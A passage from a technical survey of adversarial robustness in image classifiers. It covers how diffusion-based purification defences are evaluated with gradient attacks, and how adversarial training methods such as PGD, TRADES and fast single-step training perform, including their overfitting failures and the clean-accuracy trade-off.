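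An experiment by Nie and colleagues suggested that the protection depended heavily on randomness. When they replaced the random denoising steps with an equivalent deterministic process, clean accuracy was 90.8% but robust accuracy was 39.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attacks in a setting without randomness and concluded that these defences mainly make good attack directions hard to find and cannot remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly found that purifiers rarely restore the classifier's original response and more often smooth the perturbation into a consistent direction.

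### Why evaluation is difficult

A gradient-based attack on DiffPure has to differentiate through hundreds of denoising steps, each of which runs a network with tens of layers. Together these amount to thousands of layers, so gradients can vanish or explode. Standard software stores every intermediate result for the backward pass, so memory use grows with the number of steps. The random noise also makes each gradient unreliable.

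BPDA avoids this computation by treating the purifier as the identity function for gradients, but it works poorly here, leaving DiffPure with 81.4% accuracy. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, JPEG and simple filters are close to the identity, but diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably. Square Attack, a black-box attack, was also weak, leaving 85.4% accuracy.

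Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. They showed in a one-dimensional example that the method's error shrinks as the steps get smaller, but the example did not establish that the method was accurate enough for a full-sized network.

### Better gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shorter denoising process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker differentiates this process directly and tests the resulting adversarial example on the real defence. Under PGD with EOT at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with direct ones.

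The same approach reduced ADP's accuracy to 33.5%. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the received image, kept 24.1% accuracy, compared with 75.6% under BPDA. Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT did, so they recommended testing these defences with PGD.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) solved the memory problem without shortening the process. The attack stores only the image at each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. It also adds a second loss that pushes the denoised images away from the noisy ones at matching times, which gives the attack a useful signal partway through the chain of steps. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, it fell from 40.9% to 28.1%.

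*ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% on CIFAR-10 using PGD with EOT and full gradients, but without the second loss. Three attacks with different methods thus gave results within about a point of each other, which suggests that most of the drop from 70.6% came from better gradients.

### One draw or ten

These evaluations mostly judged each finished adversarial example by a single random purification. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one success. If an attack works on 20% of purifications, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times and reported both the average accuracy and the share of images classified correctly all ten times. Athalye and colleagues had used the opposite rule for random resizing, counting an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of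 ten.

Wang and colleagues also argued that averaging gradients can mislead the attacker. Suppose raising a colour value fools the classifier on 60% of draws, and lowering it fools the classifier on the other 40%. If the gradients are +1 for the first group and −2 for the second, their average is −0.2, so EOT lowers the value, which works on only 40% of draws. DiffHammer estimates which draws share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it sends the combined gradient back through only one purification.

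Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the existing gradient code, including DiffHammer's. In one common library, rounding could make the backward pass call the score network at slightly different times from the forward pass. Kassis and colleagues repeated the attacks with corrected gradients. They also tested a majority vote over ten purifications, which they proposed as a better way to use the defence. The accuracy of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was:

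| Attack | Average of ten draws | Correct on all ten | Correct on all ten, corrected gradients | Majority vote, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 70.7% | 36.7% | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| Standard gradient attack | 52.7% | 31.1% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| DiffAttack | 57.6% | 33.8% | 15.6% | 39.5% |
| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% | 10.2% | 38.3% |

The first two columns come from DiffHammer's evaluation, which used PGD as the standard attack, and the last two from DiffBreak's, which used AutoAttack. BPDA uses no gradient through the purifier, so its drop of only four points between the two evaluations suggests that differences unrelated to that gradient had little effect.

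The all-ten figures also include errors the defence makes without any attack. On unattacked images, DiffPure's average accuracy was 91.0%, but it classified only 76.6% of images correctly on all ten draws. The majority vote is a fairer measure for a defender with enough compute to use it, and it puts robust accuracy just under 40%. Purification can also come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for small $L_2$ changes and only by using thousands of random samples per image.

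Kassis and colleagues concluded that the special techniques in DiffAttack and DiffHammer are unnecessary once the gradients are correct. The majority-vote results for DiffPure support this, and DiffHammer did worse than the standard attack on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues attribute DiffHammer's seven-point lead in the all-ten column to chance, but that lead is 18 of 256 images, more than chance would usually produce.

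Missing gradients had an even larger effect on the results for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the received image only to guide the denoising. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.7%. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives to differentiate through it, and standard software leaves these out by default. When the attack included them, accuracy was 25.8% under a majority vote of 128 draws.

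### Broad perturbations

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that changes groups of neighbouring pixels together, because noise easily masks changes to individual pixels. It passes the image through a series of filters and adjusts each filter separately at every pixel. The attack limits how different the image looks from the original, instead of using a fixed budget. It measures this difference with LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's internal values. Even with majority voting, DiffPure kept only 2.7% to 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

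These results are not comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack may change individual values by more, but they count against the claim that purification protects against unfamiliar attacks. They also fit the simplified calculation above, in which the denoiser preserves patterns that are common in natural images. Adversarial training did not help much either. DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier kept 0.8%.

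### Time per image

On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.6 seconds with it. For ImageNet, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.1 seconds. Using fewer denoising steps saves time but lowers accuracy. In tests reported in *ADBM*, cutting DiffPure from 100 steps to ten lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 84.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 41.0%. Majority voting multiplies the computation by the number of votes, although the purifications can run in parallel.

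Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, reduced processing time by using a faster type of diffusion model. On a newer H100 processor, their method took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's multi-stage purifier.

### Two proposals from 2026

NADD also adds more noise than earlier purifiers. To stop the extra noise from erasing the object, it corrects the image during denoising to keep the result within a ring-shaped region around the original, neither too close nor too far away. Nguyen and colleagues name AutoAttack, PGD with EOT and BPDA as tests, and report a record score of 44.2% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. DiffPure once scored 44.4% in the same kind of test with the WideResNet-50-2 classifier. DiffAttack reduced that to 31.3%, and the corrected gradients in DiffBreak reduced it to 29.7% even with majority voting. NADD's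 score is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against those attacks.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, instead adjust the image repeatedly at test time. At each step, the defence adds different amounts of noise to copies of the image and denoises each copy. The copy with more noise gives a coarse estimate $u_c$, which should contain less of the perturbation, and the one with less noise gives a finer estimate $u_f$. The defence then moves the image towards

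$$u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c)$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much fine detail to restore. Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO with PGD, BPDA and AutoAttack, all with EOT, and with DiffBreak. They kept the higher-order gradients that an attack needs to pass through the repeated adjustments, and found that leaving them out could greatly inflate robust accuracy. They report that TARO improved on earlier purifiers against $L_\infty$ attacks, but that $L_2$ attacks were harder to stop without extra help, such as a model trained on adversarial perturbations.

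## Adversarial training and how it works

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights and does not alter the input image. Throughout training, the developer attacks the network and trains it to classify the attacked images correctly. The resulting classifier needs no extra component at test time.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

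$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest loss with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. If the maximum loss for an image is small enough, no permitted perturbation of that image can fool the network. But in practice PGD finds only a local maximum, and a network that resists attacks on its training images may still fail on new ones.

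For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. Let $y$ be +1 or −1, so that the margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the answer is correct. The attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, adversarial training then amounts to minimising the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

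Adversarial training changes which colour values a classifier should use. Suppose colour value $i$ is on average $\mu_i$ above the midpoint in one class and $\mu_i$ below it in the other. If its weight has the matching sign, it adds $|w_i|\mu_i$ to the average margin on unaltered images, but only $|w_i|(\mu_i - \varepsilon)$ under an attack that can change each value by up to $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or about 0.031, a value with $\mu_i = 0.1$ still contributes 0.069 per unit of weight, but one with $\mu_i = 0.02$ contributes −0.011, so a robust classifier does better without it. Thousands of such faint differences might together identify an unaltered image, and losing them is one reason adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy.

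The outer minimisation requires the gradient of a maximum, and the worst perturbation $\delta$ changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem allows the developer to ignore that change, find the worst $\delta$, treat it as a constant and differentiate with respect to the weights alone. For example, the toy loss $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, with weight $\theta$, is largest when $\delta = \theta$. The maximum is therefore $\theta^2/2$, and its slope is $\theta$. Treating $\delta$ as a constant gives a slope of $\delta$, which equals $\theta$ at the worst perturbation.

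The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but neither condition holds for a deep network attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead and found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

### The algorithm and its cost

The standard version of adversarial training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images $x$ with their labels $y$.
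2. Give each image a random starting perturbation $\delta$, with every value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
3. Run $K$ steps of PGD on each image to make $\delta$ more harmful, with the weights held fixed.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights on the perturbed images, and update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
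5. Discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

The perturbations have to be recomputed at each training step because they exploit the model's current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255 in either direction. Seven steps can move a value by 14/255, almost the full 16/255 width of the permitted range. They ran the attack once per batch, since each image gets a new random start whenever it comes up again.

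Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with $K$ attack steps therefore takes $K+1$ times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, or 11 times as much with ten steps. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the original CIFAR-10 training code on their own hardware, where the full 205 epochs (passes over the training set) took about 83 hours.

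### Training on FGSM examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM made the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L\left(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\right)$$

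On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, training on FGSM examples cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, because random changes mostly cancel out. However, the test attack was the same as the training attack, so these results don't measure how well the network would withstand a stronger one.

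### ImageNet and label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, using 50 machines. Half of each batch consisted of adversarial examples. The researchers drew a different perturbation budget for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget.

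Training on FGSM examples gave a suspicious result:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 73.4% |

The network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, an effect Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a single step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to recognise the label from it. With a linear classifier and two classes, the perturbation for one class is the exact negative of the perturbation for the other, so the perturbation alone reveals the label. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, as in the second row, where the target is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

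Removing the leak did not make the network robust to stronger attacks. Under an iterative attack towards the least likely class, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples without any gain, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

### Perturbations from other models

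Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) why single-step training fails. A network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples without becoming robust, by curving its loss surface so sharply around each image that one gradient step no longer finds a harmful perturbation.

They found the second outcome in Kurakin and colleagues' network. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack did, but on the adversarially trained one it reached only 7%. The adversarially trained network's gradient was larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10) but pointed in an unhelpful direction. The attack caused an error rate of 36.3% in the adversarially trained network when it used the gradient of an undefended Inception v4, but 26.6% when it used the network's own gradient, which is a familiar sign of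 gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other networks, trained in advance and then frozen, so the network in training could not weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradient. They aimed only at black-box robustness, and their Inception ResNet v2 won the first round of a 2017 competition in which entrants attacked each other's defences without access to the weights. They then released the network, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it, including the random resizing and padding defence of Xie and colleagues.

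### Training on PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues kept the attack on the network itself but made it strong enough that small distortions of the loss surface could not defeat it. They trained the same wide network in three ways and tested each at 8/255:

| CIFAR-10 network trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
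| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM training again produced label leaking, and it left the network less robust to PGD than ordinary training did. PGD training did worse against FGSM but far better against PGD.

Network size also mattered, as Kurakin and colleagues had suspected. A narrower network trained on PGD examples had 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under PGD attack. On MNIST, very small networks trained on PGD examples predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training worked for them.

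The larger MNIST network was simple enough to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters worked as brightness thresholds, so small changes to a pixel well below the threshold did not affect the output. Mądry and colleagues then built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image.

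The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept its 47% accuracy when Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated it, while most of the other ICLR 2018 defences fell to 9% or lower. The researchers believed that its gradients were not masked because their gradient-based attacks succeeded on some images, so the gradients were useful, and because the original evaluation had already checked for all the warning signs on their list. The other defence whose claims survived, cascade adversarial training, trains a network with added adversarial examples that were generated iteratively on another network. It kept only 15% accuracy at about half the perturbation budget.

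### TRADES

PGD training asks the network for the correct label on every attacked image and makes no separate use of the original. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative called TRADES in 2019, which splits the loss in two:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

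The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's probabilities, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. The attack in the second term does not use the correct label. It needs a random start because at $\delta = 0$ the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

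The weight $\beta$ sets the price of instability. Consider two networks that classify the same image, where the correct class has these probabilities and there is one other class:

| | Before attack | After attack | Loss with $\beta = 1$ | Loss with $\beta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident network | 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Cautious network | 70% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The confident network has the lower loss when $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 6$, a common setting on CIFAR-10, the loss is much lower for the cautious network, whose output barely changes under attack. A higher $\beta$ therefore tends to increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy. TRADES is still a standard baseline alongside PGD training, for example in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

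### Free and single-step training

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, saves time by computing the gradients with respect to the weights and the pixels in a single backward pass, then using them to update both the weights and the perturbation. The algorithm repeats this several times, typically eight, on the same batch so that the perturbation can become harmful. It cuts the number of passes over the training set by the same factor, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

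Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM and changed only the starting point. Each perturbation begins at a random point within the budget, takes one step and is clipped. This needs two forward and backward passes per batch. Their timings on CIFAR-10 match the count of passes closely:

| Method | Passes per batch | Seconds per epoch | Epochs to reach 45% under PGD | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
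| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |

Each repeat in free training counts as a separate epoch in the table. All three runs used faster learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic, which account for much of the reduction from the original 83 hours.

On ImageNet, with small perturbations of at most 2/255, single-step training reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD in 12 hours. Free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3%, or 39 hours with lower-precision arithmetic. Wong and colleagues also verified small MNIST networks exactly, so a better attack could not lower those results. With perturbations of at most 0.1, the single-step network was provably robust on 96.8% of images and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%.

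They described single-step training as just as effective as PGD training, but their own CIFAR-10 results are less favourable. With the same speed-ups and longer training, PGD training reached 50.7% and the best single-step network 46.1%. It was also fragile:

| Starting point | Step size | Typical size of the perturbation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 100% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
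| Random | 8/255 | 82% | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 89% | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 100% | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The third column gives the root-mean-square change per colour value as a share of the budget, which follows from the starting point and step size. Both networks trained on full-size perturbations ended with no robustness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through single-step training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded one such collapse. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart (about a quarter of an epoch), while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A developer who watched only clean and FGSM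 accuracy would have thought training was going well. Even accuracy under three-step PGD was misleading, because it climbed to 86%.

In the collapse, the network defeats the training attack without becoming robust, as Tramèr and colleagues described. Suppose the loss on one image is 0.1 at the start, rises to 3 after a change of 4/255 in the gradient's direction, and is back to 0.1 at 8/255. FGSM jumps straight to 8/255, where the loss is 0.1, so training on that image changes the weights little. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak after two steps. Pan recorded a cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack of 0.82 before the collapse (1 would mean identical) and 0.00 after it.

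It is less clear why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training perturbations more varied. Without it, FGSM changes each value by the full budget or not at all, so the network is never trained on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea with a modified form of PGD training. It reached 50.6% accuracy, against 50.5% for the standard form, so they concluded that variety was not crucial. They argued instead that a random start helps by making the average perturbation smaller, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. This explanation fits the two failures at full size in the table above and their finding that a random start stops working at larger budgets.

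A random start may only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that success depends on whether training can recover. Its experiment used FGSM without a random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and still ended up robust.

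*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compared the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. If the training perturbation acts as such a trigger, the collapse has much in common with label leaking.

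### Remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping, in which the developer checks accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stops training when it drops. In Wong and colleagues' tests, this preserved some robustness in the network trained with no random start, but training ended too soon, so the network reached only 38.9% robust accuracy and 71.1% clean accuracy.

Most other remedies are designed to keep the single-step attack effective. *SORA* (2026) describes some that add noise, some that adapt the step size to each image, and some that choose a better starting point. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and omits the clipping. FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations saved earlier in training. GradAlign instead penalises differences between the gradients at an image and at a nearby point, which discourages the sharp curvature behind the collapse. NuAT penalises differences between the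 network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared 21 methods using the same network design and training schedule. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
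| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% ± 0.1 | 44 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 min |
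| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD training with much less training time. The last row is the fair comparison because, they say, the single-step methods also used averaged weights. The best single-step methods came within half a point of that row's result in less than half the time. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET.

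Most collapses are also missing from the table, because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. This form of early stopping explains why plain FGSM has 37.3% and not zero, but it does not always work. ELLE, which encourages the network to be locally linear, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, as would happen if two runs kept about 47% and the third about 3%. NuAT was stable on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where LIET kept 26.6%.

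### Resetting the weights

In a November 2026 study, Pan examined the weights to find the cause of the collapse. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights. In this study, the average moved 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each batch, so a drift lasting 100 batches made up only about 5% of it. While the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD.

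Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. For checkpoints after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent on it barely pushes the weights back towards the average.

The proposed remedy is to measure accuracy under PGD on held-out images after each epoch, and to replace the current weights with the averaged weights if accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far. Pan combined this rule with a new single-step method that also penalises differences between outputs on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the method collapsed in two of four runs without the rule and in none of four with it. With the rule, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, practically the same as for PGD training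 with averaged weights. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD.

The evidence for the reset rule is thin. It rescued only one of the four protected runs, since the other three never triggered a reset, and Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. A few control experiments on the rescued run support the mechanism. Resetting the weights at a fixed epoch also saved the run, with 50.0% accuracy, whereas a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch too late and left accuracy at 7.9%. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.2%, slightly above the 26.9% of PGD training with averaged weights, but no reset occurred, so the result is due to the new loss, whose weighting Pan tuned separately for each dataset.

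The rule also works only if the averaged weights it resets to are robust. With plain FGSM training, the average drifts along with the weights, and when Pan removed the limit on resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs without rescuing the network.

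## What adversarial training costs and where it stops working

Adversarially trained classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers. Papers on robustness rarely show how many more, because they usually compare a new model only with earlier robust ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. It excludes defences that depend on randomness or optimisation at test time, so its leading models rely on adversarial training.

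### The loss of clean accuracy

Bunzel compared each model's clean accuracy with that of the best ordinary classifier for the same dataset, and with that of an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Category | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
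| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing adversarially trained models with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the models also differ in size and training data. The best ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison is CoCa, which Bunzel includes in the figures for models without extra data even though it was trained on billions of images.

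The last column is more informative, but 94 of its 184 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel had no published clean accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 and used that of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The average gaps for exact matches alone range from 4.0 points for the $L_2$ category to 14.0 for CIFAR-100. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so the 8.5-point gap there is probably the best single estimate of the loss in clean accuracy. This loss has shrunk over time. The robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%.

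### The current record

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 under standard AutoAttack. It is an adversarially trained network with MeanSparse added, an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal values. RobustBench now also lists a robust accuracy of 73.10% for this model, from an attack that used BPDA to get gradients past MeanSparse.

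The network without MeanSparse therefore holds the record, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse lost its lead on CIFAR-100 in the same way: its robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, while the network it was built on stayed at 42.66%. The top ImageNet model in VanillaBench, with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may be too high as well.

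The newest models in VanillaBench are from 2024, but the CIFAR-10 record seems to have lasted beyond that year. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the same network first.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. A simplified version of their argument uses images with one strong feature and 900 weak ones. The strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and each weak feature averages +0.1 or −0.1. All of them vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker may move each by 0.2. The best classifier for clean images weights every feature by its average, and the best one for attacked images uses only the strong feature:

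| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 901 features | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| The strong feature only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

More training data would not help here, because both classifiers are already the best possible for their purpose.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2018, that robust classifiers need more training data. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 colour values averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 4, and an attacker may change each value by up to 0.5. A simple classifier uses the average of its training examples as its weights. Trained on one example, it is about 99.9% accurate on clean images but only about 2% accurate under attack. The random errors in its weights mostly cancel out on clean images, but an attacker can exploit all of them. Three examples raise accuracy under attack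 to about 50%, and ten raise it above 99%, without reducing accuracy on clean images.

Wang and colleagues, in *Robust Alignment*, proved for the same kind of model that the examples need not have labels. If the classifier labels them itself, about $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples are enough to close the gap between clean and robust error, where $d$ is the number of input values.

Wang and colleagues also blame the training method. They identified the CIFAR-10 training images that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 could push into another class, and varied how strongly they perturbed these images in training. This barely affected final robustness but changed clean accuracy, whereas weaker perturbations on the other images reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training may therefore lose some clean accuracy on borderline images without gaining any robustness.

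The first argument applies to real photographs only to the extent that the permitted changes can erase the differences between classes. If they cannot, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, even if nobody knows how to train it. On CIFAR-10, larger training sets have raised clean and robust accuracy together, which suggests that too little training data explains much of the loss in accuracy.

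### Robust overfitting

If adversarial training runs too long, robust accuracy on test images can peak and then fall, while the training loss keeps improving and clean accuracy stays roughly stable. Leslie Rice and colleagues described this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it does not depend on a weak training attack, so it also affects training with PGD.

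Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, traced the fall in robust accuracy on test images during adversarial training to the memorisation of difficult training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. In their main run, robust accuracy on test images began to fall at epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped. The network then began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images, while its accuracy on the 10,000 easiest did not change.

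They then trained networks on only one of these two groups:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

The hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, but adversarial training on them produced a network that did worse than random guessing when attacked. Removing them from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%, so hard images may also account for part of the trade-off between the two.

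Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, give a theoretical reason why long training is risky. For a large training set, their upper limit on the gap between training and test loss is approximately

$$\frac{2L_\theta\,(4\beta\gamma + 2L_\theta)}{2\beta_\theta + L_\theta^2}\;T$$

where $\gamma$ is the perturbation budget, $T$ is the number of training steps, and the other symbols measure how sharply the network and its gradients can change. The limit grows with both the budget and the length of training. However, it also grows with $T$ when the budget is zero, so it does not explain why adversarial training overfits so much more than ordinary training.

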